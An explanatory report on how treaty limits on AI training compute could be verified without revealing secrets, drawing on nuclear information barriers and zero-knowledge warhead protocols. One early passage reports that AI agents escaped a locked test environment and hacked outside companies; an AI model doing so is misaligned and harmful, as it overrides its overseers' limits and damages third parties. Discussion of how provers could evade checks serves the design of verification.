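# Information barriers and zero-knowledge proofs for verifying AI limits without revealing capabilities

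## What must be proved, and what must stay secret?

Verification in arms control means checking that the parties to an agreement keep to it. States that wanted to limit artificial intelligence would need it, much as states that limit warheads do. Suppose two rivals agree that neither will train an AI model with more than a set amount of computation. Each has to convince the other that it has kept the limit, and wants to do so without revealing its models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts such a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a chip, and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The paper lists leaks of sensitive information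 among the risks of its proposal.

The prover is the party whose compliance is in question, and the verifier is the party that checks it. When two rival states check each other, each is both prover and verifier, so each wants to check its rival strictly while revealing little about itself. Nuclear inspectors faced the same conflict over warheads, whose designs no state will reveal.

The matter became urgent in the summer of 2026. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. A week later, in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies warned that AI research might soon be automated and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. They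 asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for setting a deliberate, shared pace of AI development.

### What a FLOP limit limits

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and an architecture, which specifies how many layers of arithmetic an input passes through and how the layers connect. Training sets the weights. The developer's computers run batches of text through the model, measure how far its output is from the wanted output, adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this for weeks or months. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes. Inference is the later use of the finished model, when the weights stay fixed and the chips compute answers to requests.

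*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) cites a training compute of about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights. If each chip sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a realistic rate for this hardware, the run would have lasted about 67 days. The same machines would have reached the 10²⁴ limit in under two days, so a verifier would learn little from monthly visits.

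Laws already use compute thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes systemic risk in general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a US executive order used 10²⁶ until it was revoked in 2025. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that both thresholds relied on self-reporting by developers. Self-reporting may be enough for a domestic regulator that can issue subpoenas, but it is unlikely to satisfy a rival state.

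The main reason to limit computation, rather than models or the ideas behind them, is that computing hardware is physical. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* notes that frontier training needs enormous amounts of compute, and that states can detect, count and withhold the machines, whereas algorithms and data are easy to copy. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, considered accounting for electricity instead and found it worse because electricity has so many other uses. The concentrated supply chain also helps. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, observe that ASML makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory.

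The physical bulk also makes a lower cut-off workable. The draft by Scher and colleagues bans keeping more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. At the rate assumed above, 16 chips would need about five years for 10²⁴ operations. Training under the limit does not show that a model is harmless, and Baker and colleagues warn that a rule of the form "fewer than X FLOP" may miss its policy goal.

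### What a rival would gain

The weights are the most obvious secret. At two bytes per weight, those of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on a few ordinary disks. Published estimates put the cost of training the model at 60 to 120 million dollars. A rival who copied the weights would have the model without paying for a training run or breaking a treaty that limits only training runs.

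Architecture and training methods are worth most to a side that is short of chips. Chhabra (2025), in testimony to the US Senate, said that Chinese laboratories make up for having less compute partly by extracting trade secrets and partly by distillation, the training of a smaller model to mimic a larger one. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) start from the same premise in *How to pace the US frontier* and argue that slower American progress would slow China too, because there would be less to distil or steal. If a treaty limits both sides to the same number of operations, the side with the better method gets the better model, and an inspection that revealed the method would remove the only advantage the treaty had left that side.

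Training data is expensive to collect and may contain users' private information. It can also reveal a purpose, as a collection of weapons-design documents would. Military uses are sensitive because states fear that others will exploit weak points in their industrial and military systems, which is the reason Harack (2026) gives in *AI Verification* for state secrecy in general. A log of the timing and size of a defence ministry's workloads could expose plans or dependence even if the verifier never saw a prompt.

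The sources disagree about how sensitive total capacity is. Baker and colleagues regard the ownership and location of chips as less sensitive than their use, because those facts help a competitor less directly, and they note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. The UN Scientific Advisory Board is more wary, and holds that location or capacity figures could reveal other strategic information. A national total that satellites and sales records already suggest is probably less sensitive than the share of it that a state could turn to a crash programme. Unlike the other secrets, however, capacity cannot be hidden from the verifier entirely, because nobody can show that all chip time is accounted for without a figure for the total.

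The verifier also has secrets to keep. Harack gives the example of a test of whether a model understands biological weapons. The test may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and a prover who saw the questions could train the model to pass. This secrecy hardly matters for a limit on FLOP alone, but it would matter for a rule about what models can do.

How much protection all this needs depends on who is inspecting. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, assumes that the prover is a government working with all its companies to cheat covertly, and that the verifier is a similar alliance trying to use inspections to steal weights, code and data. This may well overstate the threat in ordinary cases, but it is hard to see negotiators for either the United States or China accepting a milder assumption about the other side.

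### Three separate claims

Baker and colleagues break the claim "We kept the limit" into parts that need different evidence. Suppose the prover declares one training run of 8 × 10²³ FLOP, well under the limit.

The declaration may be false, for example if the run actually used 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Subgoal 1A in their scheme is to check that the declared work took place as described. An accurate declaration may still describe a breach, so subgoal 1B is to check the declared work against the rule. For a FLOP limit, 1B requires little more than comparing two numbers. For a rule such as "no training on data about pathogens", it could be harder than 1A.

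The prover may also have done undeclared work, such as training a second model, either in the same data centre (subgoal 2A) or in a building the verifier doesn't know about (subgoal 2B). This report uses "full accounting" to mean evidence that no chip time is missing from the declarations. Even a flawless proof about the declared run does not provide that evidence.

Baker and colleagues treat a verification regime as roughly as strong as its weakest subgoal, since a rational violator will choose the route with the lowest chance of detection. They add that a violator could hide part of a forbidden run inside a declared workload and the rest in an undeclared cluster, with each part too small to notice. To address this, they propose a safety margin, such as setting the threshold for each subgoal at half the real one.

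Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden clusters to be the first thing that defeats verification as the compute needed for a violation falls. They report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it could attribute about 1.1 million to China, and the rest belong to a mix of smaller firms and unknown owners. Satellites reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A site of that size would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days, by the earlier calculation. Cryptography cannot close this gap, because a proof has to be about some record and a hidden data centre supplies none. States would have to track chips from the factory onwards and use ordinary intelligence work to close it.

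### Proving without showing

For the declared work, cryptography offers a way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing the grounds for it. A Sudoku puzzle illustrates how this works.

A prover has solved a Sudoku puzzle and wants to convince a doubtful verifier that a solution exists without revealing it. The prover lays a numbered card on every square, face up on the printed clues and face down everywhere else. The verifier picks a row, column or box at random. The prover gathers its nine cards face down, shuffles them, and turns them over. If they show the digits one to nine, the prover passes the round, lays all the cards out again, and waits for the next pick.

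The face-down cards are a commitment, since they fix the answer before the prover knows the question. The shuffle makes the procedure a zero-knowledge proof, because the verifier sees only the digits one to nine in random order, as any correct row would show them, and learns nothing about where a digit belongs. A proof is sound if a false statement passes only with a very small, known probability. If the puzzle has no solution, at least one of its 27 rows, columns and boxes must be wrong, so a cheating prover passes a single round with a probability of at most 26/27. Repeating the test lowers this maximum to about 2 percent after 100 rounds and about one in 80,000 after 300.

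*zkLLMPoT* (2026), a paper on proofs about the training of language models, defines a public statement *x* and a private witness *w* that makes *x* true. In the puzzle, *w* is the solution. Under the treaty, *x* might be "the run behind this commitment used at most 10²⁴ FLOP", and *w* would be the architecture, data and weights. The paper also lists completeness, which means an honest prover with a true statement can always produce a proof that an honest verifier accepts.

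On a computer, the face-down card is replaced by a hash, a function that turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint of fixed length. *If you can't trust then verify*, a plain-language account of data-centre checks, stresses that changing one bit of the file changes the fingerprint completely. The 810 gigabytes of weights shrink to perhaps 32 bytes, from which nobody can work back to the model. If the contents are short or guessable, a verifier could hash every guess and compare, so the prover first mixes in a secret random number. A commitment proves only that the data has not changed since the prover made the commitment, and the data may have been false from the start.

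### How many checks are enough

Checking every record of a large data centre would be hopelessly slow, so most proposals have the verifier draw records at random. If a fraction *p* of the records hides a violation, one check misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent checks all miss with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one violation is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

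When *p* is 1 percent and *n* is 300, the chance of finding at least one violation is about 95 percent. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 3,200 checks, which detect a violation rate of 0.1 percent with 96 percent confidence. As a rule of thumb, if *n* checks find no violations, the verifier can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 3/*n*.

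*If you can't trust then verify* adds that the number of checks does not depend on the size of the data centre. This is true if a forbidden run takes up a fixed fraction of the data centre's work. But a treaty limit is a fixed number of operations, which is a smaller fraction of a larger data centre's work, so the verifier needs more checks. A secret run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take up about 0.5 percent of a year's work on 16,384 H100s, and about 620 checks would have a 95 percent chance of finding it. On 100,000 chips, it would take up about 0.08 percent, and the verifier would need about 3,800 checks, which is still only about ten a day.

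The formula holds only under three conditions, which a treaty would have to secure. The prover must commit to the records before the verifier draws the sample, or the prover could alter the records selected. The records must cover all chip time, because unrecorded time can't be sampled. Each check must also reliably detect any violation in the record it examines. If checks detect only half of violations, the verifier needs twice as many checks.

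A detection probability below 95 percent may be enough to deter a state with much to lose. Cankaya, borrowing a model from cryptography, argues that cheating stops being worthwhile once the probability of detection multiplied by the loss from exposure exceeds the expected gain. False alarms could be harder to handle. If one honest record in a thousand fails its check because of a technical fault, 3,800 checks a year will produce about four false alarms, and a mismatched hash looks the same whether fraud or a cosmic ray caused it. Cankaya proposes that both sides agree in advance on a procedure for disclosing information in steps, ending in a finding of either malfunction or deliberate cheating.

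## How do nuclear information barriers work?

Nuclear treaties have mostly avoided the question of what is inside a warhead. The agreements between the United States and Russia limited deployed strategic weapons, which inspectors could count by way of missile silos, submarines and bombers, as Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. A warhead in storage has no launcher to give it away. If a treaty limited stored warheads, or gave a state credit for dismantling them, an inspector would have to stand in front of a sealed container and decide whether it held what the host declared. (Host and inspector are the usual words in this field for the prover and the verifier.)

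The inspector does not need to open the container, because the plutonium or uranium inside emits radiation that passes through the walls. But someone could learn too much from that radiation.

### What the radiation reveals

Each plutonium isotope emits gamma rays at its own fixed energies. A high-purity germanium detector measures the energy of each gamma ray it absorbs, and a computer plots the number detected at each energy as a histogram called a gamma spectrum. The positions of the peaks identify the isotopes, and the relative heights of the peaks give the isotopes' proportions. Metal and shielding absorb low-energy gamma rays more strongly than high-energy ones, so a physicist can also estimate how much material the rays crossed by comparing several peaks from one isotope. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and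 Glaser, 2019) describes such spectra as characteristic of an object's isotopes, mass and geometry, and warns that radiation measurements could help a rival reverse-engineer a weapon.

Gamma rays alone do not give the mass of a thick piece of plutonium, because the dense metal absorbs most of those that start deeper than a few millimetres. Neutrons do get out, and most of them come from plutonium-240, whose nuclei split spontaneously and often release several neutrons at once. A neutron multiplicity counter surrounds the container with detectors and records how many neutrons arrive almost together, which separates these bursts from stray single neutrons. A computer can then work out the mass of plutonium-240 from the bursts.

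To calculate the total plutonium mass from the mass of plutonium-240, the computer needs the isotope ratio from the gamma spectrum. One test material was plutonium with 17.2 percent plutonium-240, and another was weapons-grade plutonium with 6.6 percent. One kilogram of the first contains 172 grams of plutonium-240, as do about 2.6 kilograms of the second. An inspector who knew only the amount of plutonium-240 could not tell which of the two was in the container.

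### From detector to light

An information barrier lets the detectors take all these measurements but shows the inspector only an agreed, unclassified result. The best-documented design is AVNG, short for "attribute verification with neutrons and gamma rays". Experts from the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) specified it together, and VNIIEF, the Russian nuclear weapons laboratory in Sarov, built it.

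AVNG makes an attribute measurement, which tests whether an object has a declared property. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) lists three attributes: plutonium is present, the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1, and the plutonium mass is above an agreed threshold. The ratio separates weapons-grade plutonium from the kind that builds up in fuel during long use in a reactor. The experts had not settled the mass threshold in 2001. The finished machine used 2 kilograms, according to *AVNG System Demonstration* (Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, 2010).

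A working day starts with a calibration on known radioactive sources and a background measurement with an empty container. If either fails, the machine will not measure plutonium. The operator then loads the sealed container into the neutron counter, closes the door and presses a button. Buttons and switches are the only controls. Both detectors run at the same time, so that classified numbers stay in memory as briefly as possible.

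Take a test source of 3.5 kilograms from the AVNG demonstration. The software finds the peaks of plutonium in the gamma spectrum, which settles the first attribute. The peak heights give an isotope ratio *r* of about 0.072, below 0.1, which settles the second. The neutron bursts correspond to about 231 grams of plutonium-240. If nearly all the plutonium consists of the two isotopes, the total mass is roughly

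231 × (1 + 1/*r*) ≈ 3,400 grams,

with the small remainder in other isotopes. This is above 2 kilograms. Three green lights come on, as they did in the demonstration, and the inspector learns none of the numbers.

The barrier consists of everything that keeps the measurement data from getting out by another route. In the specification that Langner and colleagues describe, metal shielding stops electromagnetic signals from entering or leaving. The software is stored in read-only memory and the measurements in volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. The system has no disk drives. The few permitted signals pass through one-way data barriers. If anyone breaks into the system during a classified measurement, a separate circuit called the security watchdog cuts the power to erase the data.

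An inspector who sees only a single light has little reason to trust the result. AVNG therefore also has an open mode, in which the inspector measures unclassified plutonium and sees the full spectrum, the neutron results and the calculated values. This helps only if the machine does the same thing in both modes. *AVNG Authentication Features* (Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, 2010) describes how the designers tried to guarantee that with two computers. A control computer receives the signal that marks a container as classified or unclassified. A measurement computer does the physics calculations and sends the results to the control computer over a one-way link. The control computer cannot send anything back, so the calculations cannot depend on how the container is marked.

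### Attributes and templates

Three green lights prove that the container holds at least 2 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium, but not that it holds a warhead, since a plain lump of the same metal would pass. The host could also remove 1.4 kilograms from a 3.5-kilogram component and still get three green lights. Glaser and colleagues point out that the host can use published thresholds to work out exactly which diversions will go undetected. A higher threshold would reduce how much the host could remove undetected, but a threshold just under the true mass would reveal that mass.

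A template measurement is stricter. It compares the object with a reference object that both sides accept as genuine, for example a warhead that inspectors picked at random from a deployed missile. Kütt and Glaser built a template system that sorts about 262,000 gamma rays into twelve broad energy bins and computes

χ² = Σ (*M*ᵢ − *T*ᵢ)² / *T*ᵢ,

where *M*ᵢ is the count in bin *i* for the inspected object and *T*ᵢ the count for the template. Random noise adds about one per bin, so a true match should score somewhere near twelve if nothing else varies. Real warheads of one type differ slightly in age and manufacture, and the two sides would have to negotiate how high a score to tolerate. Kütt and Glaser set their limit at 100 for the test.

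A template match can show better than any list of attributes that the host has not removed material or substituted another type of warhead. It also takes minutes, while an attribute measurement takes hours, and it works with a cheaper detector. But the method depends on a genuine reference object. If the host supplies a fake as the reference, every identical fake will match it. A template made only from gamma rays may also miss changes deep inside the metal, and a careful host could cheat within any tolerance allowed for manufacturing differences.

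A template system has to store its classified reference spectrum between inspections, while an attribute system stores only its thresholds, which are public. Kütt and Glaser call this storage requirement a fundamental disadvantage of templates. It is a major reason negotiators have so far preferred attributes, even though Glaser and colleagues expect deeper cuts in arsenals to require templates.

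### What the programmes built

In the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002, Russia and the United States sought a way to put plutonium from their weapons programmes under permanent IAEA monitoring while it was still in classified form. The Arms Control Association's *The Trilateral Initiative* explains that the IAEA's normal safeguards exist to keep civilian material out of weapons and were not designed for classified material. According to *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, the plutonium would first undergo an attribute test, and inspectors would then seal and monitor the containers.

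American experts showed a first prototype to their partners at Los Alamos in June 1999. It combined an ordinary desktop computer running standard IAEA software with a custom microcomputer running as little software as possible, because the builders wanted workshop participants to debate the alternatives. That debate led to the AVNG specification. *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (Shea, 2001) noted that the parties had not yet made a legal commitment, and the effort ended without an agreement in 2002 as politics in both countries changed.

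On 16 August 2000, a Russian delegation at Los Alamos watched an American attribute system measure a pit, the plutonium core of a nuclear weapon. The system confirmed the pit's declared characteristics without releasing classified data, as *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration* records. This was the nearest any of these programmes came to a real warhead. The system tested the three attributes in the Trilateral Initiative and three more, which were the plutonium's age, its symmetry and the absence of oxide. The mass threshold was only 500 grams. The United States had already declassified the fact that all its plutonium pits contain at least that much, so the Russians learned nothing new about pits from a green light.

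The order of the measurements was meant to address the suspicion that the machine might behave differently in secure mode. The Americans first measured two unclassified plutonium sources in open mode, then switched to secure mode to measure the pit, and then, still in secure mode, remeasured whichever unclassified source the Russians chose. An identical result in both modes was evidence that the switch had not changed the machine's behaviour, at least for that source.

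Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Technical Statement of Work for the Four-Attribute Measurement System with Information Barrier* (2001) set out a version for the Fissile Material Storage Facility in Russia. AVNG's planners intended it for the same building. The United States paid for AVNG, which was not finished until 2009. Smith and MacArthur (2019) note in *AVNG* that the Russian builders relied more on software than the Americans had and enclosed the detectors in a shielded room instead of shielded cabinets.

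The AVNG demonstration took three days in June 2009. The machine and the plutonium were in a secure area in Sarov, and the American observers sat in a conference room elsewhere on the site. Each afternoon, they watched a video of that morning's measurements. To show that the video was genuine, the Russians filmed objects that the Americans had given them that day, such as an airline baggage tag, and waved at the camera when the Americans asked them to by telephone.

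Kondratov and colleagues report that every assay produced the right pattern of lights, including for a decoy that emitted neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. The machine also shut itself down correctly when the operators opened a door in secure mode, cut the power or pressed the emergency stop. The assays are limited evidence, though, because the only plutonium measured in secure mode was an unclassified one-kilogram source in a container disguised as a classified one. The assays of those three days do not include the hardest of the four certified sources, a two-kilogram piece with a ratio of 0.10, which put it exactly at both thresholds.

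Britain and Norway started their own project in 2007, the first in which a state without nuclear weapons helped to design such equipment. Norway could not lawfully learn anything useful for building a weapon, so the partners began with cobalt-60 in place of plutonium. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom–Norway Initiative* (2010) describes two prototypes, one built in each country from a joint design, each with a germanium detector, a battery-powered electronic unit, and a red and a green light. Both worked in an exercise in Norway in June 2009, in which inspectors followed the dismantling of a mock bomb containing a cobalt-60 source.

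A later version tested only the isotope ratio of real plutonium. The partners tried it on samples of a few hundred grams at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, changed the analysis to make it more accurate, and tested it again on standard samples in 2014. Even so, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) calls the device a research tool and warns that using it in real inspections would be difficult.

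No state has used any of these machines to verify a treaty. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, described two American template systems as already operational in 2003, but it was discussing candidates for future warhead inspections. Kütt and Glaser concluded in 2019 that nearly thirty years of work had produced no viable and widely accepted system, and that distrust of the hardware and software had kept such measurements out of arms control. Distrust is probably only part of the explanation. There was also no treaty that needed an information barrier, and the Trilateral Initiative stopped for political reasons while its engineers were still making progress.

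### Who handles it last?

The technical problem is that the host and the inspector must both trust the same equipment. The host has to check that it is safe and releases no secrets, which is called certification. The inspector has to check that its lights report a genuine measurement, which is called authentication. Either check is fairly easy for a party that can do what it likes with the equipment. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) explain in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* that doing both is harder because each party wants to be the last to handle the machine before the measurement. If the inspector goes last, they could add a hidden memory or transmitter, and if the host does, they could add a hidden switch that turns on the green light.

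In practice, the host is usually the last party to control the equipment before it is used. Luke (2010), in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*, expects the host to provide the equipment even after a joint design, because anything that enters a weapons plant has to satisfy the plant's safety and security rules. Brotz, in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, counts equipment as supplied by whichever party last had sole control of it, so even a commercial detector counts as the host's after a week in the host's storeroom. The inspector can't take the equipment apart after it is used, because it has handled classified data.

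The inspector can test the machine on known plutonium, but that plutonium has to be unclassified, and Langner and colleagues concede that it may be quite unlike the objects under inspection. A rigged machine could give correct answers for every reference source and falsely show green when the radiation looked like that of a warhead container. AVNG's one-way link would not prevent this, because the radiation, not the label, would trigger the false result. Tampering would be even harder to find in the hardware. Philippe and d'Errico (2020), in *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections*, note that a manufacturer can alter a chip below the level of individual transistors.

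Secrecy also makes accidental faults harder to find. The two American prototypes had intermittent faults in secure mode that did not appear in open mode, and the engineers lost much time over them because secure mode gave no diagnostic information. Langner and colleagues suggested showing error codes on a display that only the host could read. An inspector might well object to this, so the proposal included another data barrier to show that the host was not using the display to interfere.

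### Remedies

Joint design was the first remedy, and it got furthest. The American observers in Sarov recognised every component of AVNG because they had discussed the plans with the Russians for years. Luke concludes that adversaries can design such a machine together, but that it takes a great deal of work. The experts met twice a year and spoke every month, yet the project took so long that much of the staff changed. The British and Norwegian team wrote the same analysis in both a high-level programming language and assembly code, which is close to the machine's own instructions, to see which was easier to authenticate. However, a joint design does not show that the machine in the room was built to that design.

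Random selection is a way to check that. In the procedure MacArthur and colleagues propose, the host certifies several identical copies. The inspector picks one at random for the measurement and another to take home and dismantle. The copy taken home is never exposed to secret information, so the host has no reason to withhold it.

How well this works depends on how many copies the inspector dismantles. Suppose the host makes ten and secretly alters *k* of them. If the inspector dismantles one, the host succeeds when the copy in use is altered and the dismantled copy is not, which has a probability of

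(*k*/10) × ((10 − *k*)/9).

The host succeeds 10 percent of the time with one altered copy and 28 percent with five. If the inspector dismantles all nine unused copies, the host can risk altering only one, and still succeeds 10 percent of the time. These figures assume that the inspector would recognise any alteration, which Brotz doubts is possible yet. Checking that two pieces of software are identical is easy, but there are no tools for many of the checks needed to show that a finished circuit does exactly what its design specifies.

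MacArthur and colleagues admit that random selection can be cumbersome and expensive, because somebody has to guard every copy from the factory to the inspection. They describe joint development as partially tested. The British and Norwegian device was built for a version of this idea. The host could swap any module on request, and after use inspectors could examine every module except the one that had processed the data.

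Two other proposals change who supplies what. In *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Philippe, Barak and Glaser propose that the inspector supply the barrier and the host keep it. The host runs the measurement inside a shielded enclosure, with the inspector present, and commits to the results without yet showing them. It then tests the device for as long as it likes, destroying it if necessary, and releases the results once it is satisfied that the device works as agreed. The tests would have to detect whether the inspector had rigged the device so that its passes and fails revealed something else, such as whether the mass exceeds some secret figure.

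*Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the host and the inspector supply different parts of the device. The host supplies the hardware that processes the secret data, the inspector supplies the program that runs on it, and each side has its own unit for reading the result. The host therefore controls the paths by which data could leave, while the inspector controls the calculation. This is a design concept, and the inspector's program still has to run on the host's chip.

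An unusual remedy is to use very old computers. Most barrier prototypes were meant to be simple but were not. One American system ran Windows XP, and Kütt and Glaser's first attempt, in 2015, ran Linux on a fast modern chip. Their second used an Apple IIe from the early 1980s. Its processor, the MOS 6502, has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern processor, and hobbyists have mapped its entire circuit from photographs. It has too little capacity to hide much in, and nobody in the 1970s would have planted a flaw in a home-computer chip to defeat a warhead inspection 50 years later.

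The Apple was fast enough to complete a measurement in two to three minutes, and its software takes up about 4,000 bytes. Kütt and Glaser ran 150 measurements on a cobalt-60 source that matched the template and 150 on the same source with a little caesium-137 added, and the χ² scores separated the two groups completely. They did not test the device on plutonium. As a template system, it still has to store a classified reference, for which they were considering punched cards. The converter that digitises the detector's signal and the module that supplies its high voltage also need authenticating. An inspector would have to check that the old chip really is old, perhaps with X-ray microscopy, since a host could put a modern circuit in the same casing.

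Philippe and colleagues suspect that it may be impossible to both certify and authenticate a barrier. They work mostly on zero-knowledge measurements, which never record the secret, so the electronics cannot leak it. Some designers of AI monitoring share this distrust of electronics and try to avoid relying on a chip that both sides must trust.

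## Can a warhead be authenticated without measuring its secrets?

An information barrier must protect data that its detectors have already collected. In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014) proposed a way to avoid collecting that data. They arrange the measurement so that every genuine warhead gives the same result, which both sides know beforehand, and only a fake gives a different one.

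Physics World's *Nuclear-inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* explains the idea with a game. Alice wants to prove to Bob that her two cups contain the same number of marbles, *N*, without telling him *N*. She brings two buckets and claims that each holds 100 − *N* marbles. Bob decides which cup she empties into which bucket, then counts the marbles in each bucket. If both hold 100, he has some evidence that the cups held the same number, and he still does not know *N*.

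Suppose Alice is lying and the cups hold 30 and 40 marbles. She can put 70 marbles in one bucket and 60 in the other, but half the time Bob will pair the cups with the wrong buckets and count 90 and 110.

In an inspection, warheads replace the cups, neutrons replace the marbles and detectors replace the buckets. Glaser and colleagues' first version, from 2012, loaded the detectors with random numbers, which required a hypothetical detector that kept only three binary digits of its count. The later version needs only a detector that can add.

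### How the inspection works

A generator fires neutrons with an energy of 14 million electronvolts (MeV) at the sealed container. Different materials remove different shares of the neutrons from the beam (44 percent for 2.5 centimetres of steel, 27 percent for the same thickness of aluminium), so an array of detectors behind a warhead would normally record a shadow image of its interior.

The detectors are glass tubes of gel with thousands of microscopic droplets per cubic centimetre. The droplets are superheated, meaning they are above their boiling point but have not yet boiled. A fast neutron can vaporise a droplet into a visible bubble. The bubbles stay in the gel, so a second exposure adds to the first. The tubes don't respond to gamma rays and contain no electronics to tamper with.

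Glaser, Barak and Goldston had already set out the steps in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier* (2013):

1. The inspector picks a reference warhead at random from a deployment site. Both sides bring it to the test facility in a sealed container, along with the items for inspection.
2. The two sides agree on a target count, *N*max. This is the count a detector would reach if nothing stood in the beam.
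3. The inspector announces which container orientations and detector positions to measure.
4. The host works out in private how many bubbles a genuine warhead would produce in each detector. It then exposes the detectors to neutrons in advance, so that each already contains the number missing from *N*max. This stored count is the preload. The host makes two sets of preloaded detectors and wraps them in opaque covers.
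5. The inspector chooses at random which detectors go behind the reference warhead and which go behind the test item.
6. The host fires the same number of neutrons at both.
7. The two sides count the bubbles. If the items are alike and the host was honest, every detector contains about *N*max.

The preloads amount to a photographic negative of the warhead. The measurement adds the positive, and the sum is a uniform grey.

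### A worked example

If the target is 5,000 bubbles and a genuine warhead would produce 3,200 in one detector, the host preloads that detector with 1,800. Another detector sits behind thicker metal, where a genuine warhead would produce only 1,000, so the host preloads it with 4,000. After measuring a genuine warhead, both detectors contain about 5,000. The inspector must never see a preload, because anyone who knew the 1,800 could subtract it from 5,000 and recover the secret count of 3,200.

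The word "about" matters here, because the noise in a count can also carry information. Neutrons produce bubbles independently and at random, so the counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. The preload has the same kind of noise, since the host makes it with neutrons too. The sum of two independent Poisson counts is again a Poisson count:

Poisson(1,800) + Poisson(3,200) = Poisson(5,000).

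The standard deviation of the total is √5,000, or about 71 bubbles. It is the same for the detector behind the thicker metal, because 4,000 and 1,000 also add up to a mean of 5,000.

If the host could insert exactly 1,800 bubbles in the first detector and exactly 4,000 in the second, both totals would still average 5,000, but only the measurement would add noise. The standard deviation would be √3,200, about 57, for the first detector and √1,000, about 32, for the second. An inspector who collected enough readings could infer the thickness of the metal from the scatter. When the preload is also random, the inspector receives only numbers that any computer given the target of 5,000 could have generated before the inspection.

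If the test item lets 5 percent more neutrons through to the first detector than the reference does, the detector gains about 3,360 bubbles instead of 3,200, and its total rises to 5,160. The excess of 160 is 2.3 standard deviations. A genuine item would produce a deviation that large about once in 42 readings, so a few detectors in an array of several hundred would show one by chance, and a single such reading is weak evidence of a real difference. But if ten such detectors all show the same 5 percent difference, their combined total is 1,600 too high, which is more than seven times the standard deviation of 224.

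### The odds for a cheating host

Suppose the test item is a fake. If the host preloads both sets of detectors for a genuine warhead, the fake fails whichever set it gets. The host has a better chance if it preloads one set for the genuine warhead and the other for the fake. It then passes if the inspector matches each set to the item it was preloaded for, which happens half the time. If the two sides repeat the procedure with new preloads and a new random choice each time, the host has a (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32, chance of passing five rounds, so the inspector catches the fraud about 97 percent of the time.

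The 2013 version can improve the inspector's odds of catching a fake by having the inspector make a separate choice for every pair of detectors. A host with a fake would then have to be lucky at every position where the fake detectably differs from a real warhead, so even one round would be very risky for the host.

Testing many items together also makes a fake easier to catch. Philippe and colleagues considered a test of 25 items and one reference, for which the host prepares 26 negatives. If one item is a fake with its own matching negative, the inspector has only a 1 in 26 chance of pairing the two, so the host has a 96 percent chance of being caught in a single pass.

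These figures assume that the test always detects a mismatch. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) allows for a test that misses one mismatch in ten. For ten items including the reference, the host's best strategy has a 1/10 chance of succeeding through a lucky pairing and a 9/10 × 1/10 chance of succeeding because the test misses a mismatch after an unlucky pairing, for a total of 19 percent. The paper suggests that this might already deter a host, and repeating the test would lower the host's chance of success.

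The host also risks revealing its secrets if it cheats, because a mismatch leaves part of an image on the detectors. Glaser sees this as a built-in deterrent. "I may get away with it once," he told Davinroy (2015), in an article also titled *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, but over time the fraud would fail and reveal the secret to the inspector. This is an advantage over an information barrier, where a host caught cheating reveals only a red light. However, an honest host that fails a test by accident could also reveal secrets.

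### Simulations and the Princeton experiment

The first tests were computer simulations. In 2012, the group simulated removing 800 grams of plutonium from a simple model of a pit, and the difference was visible. In 2013, they simulated the British Test Object, a ball 19 centimetres across with rings of polystyrene, tungsten, aluminium, graphite and steel. It contains no nuclear material, and weapons scientists use it to calibrate imaging systems. The simulated fake had lead in place of the tungsten.

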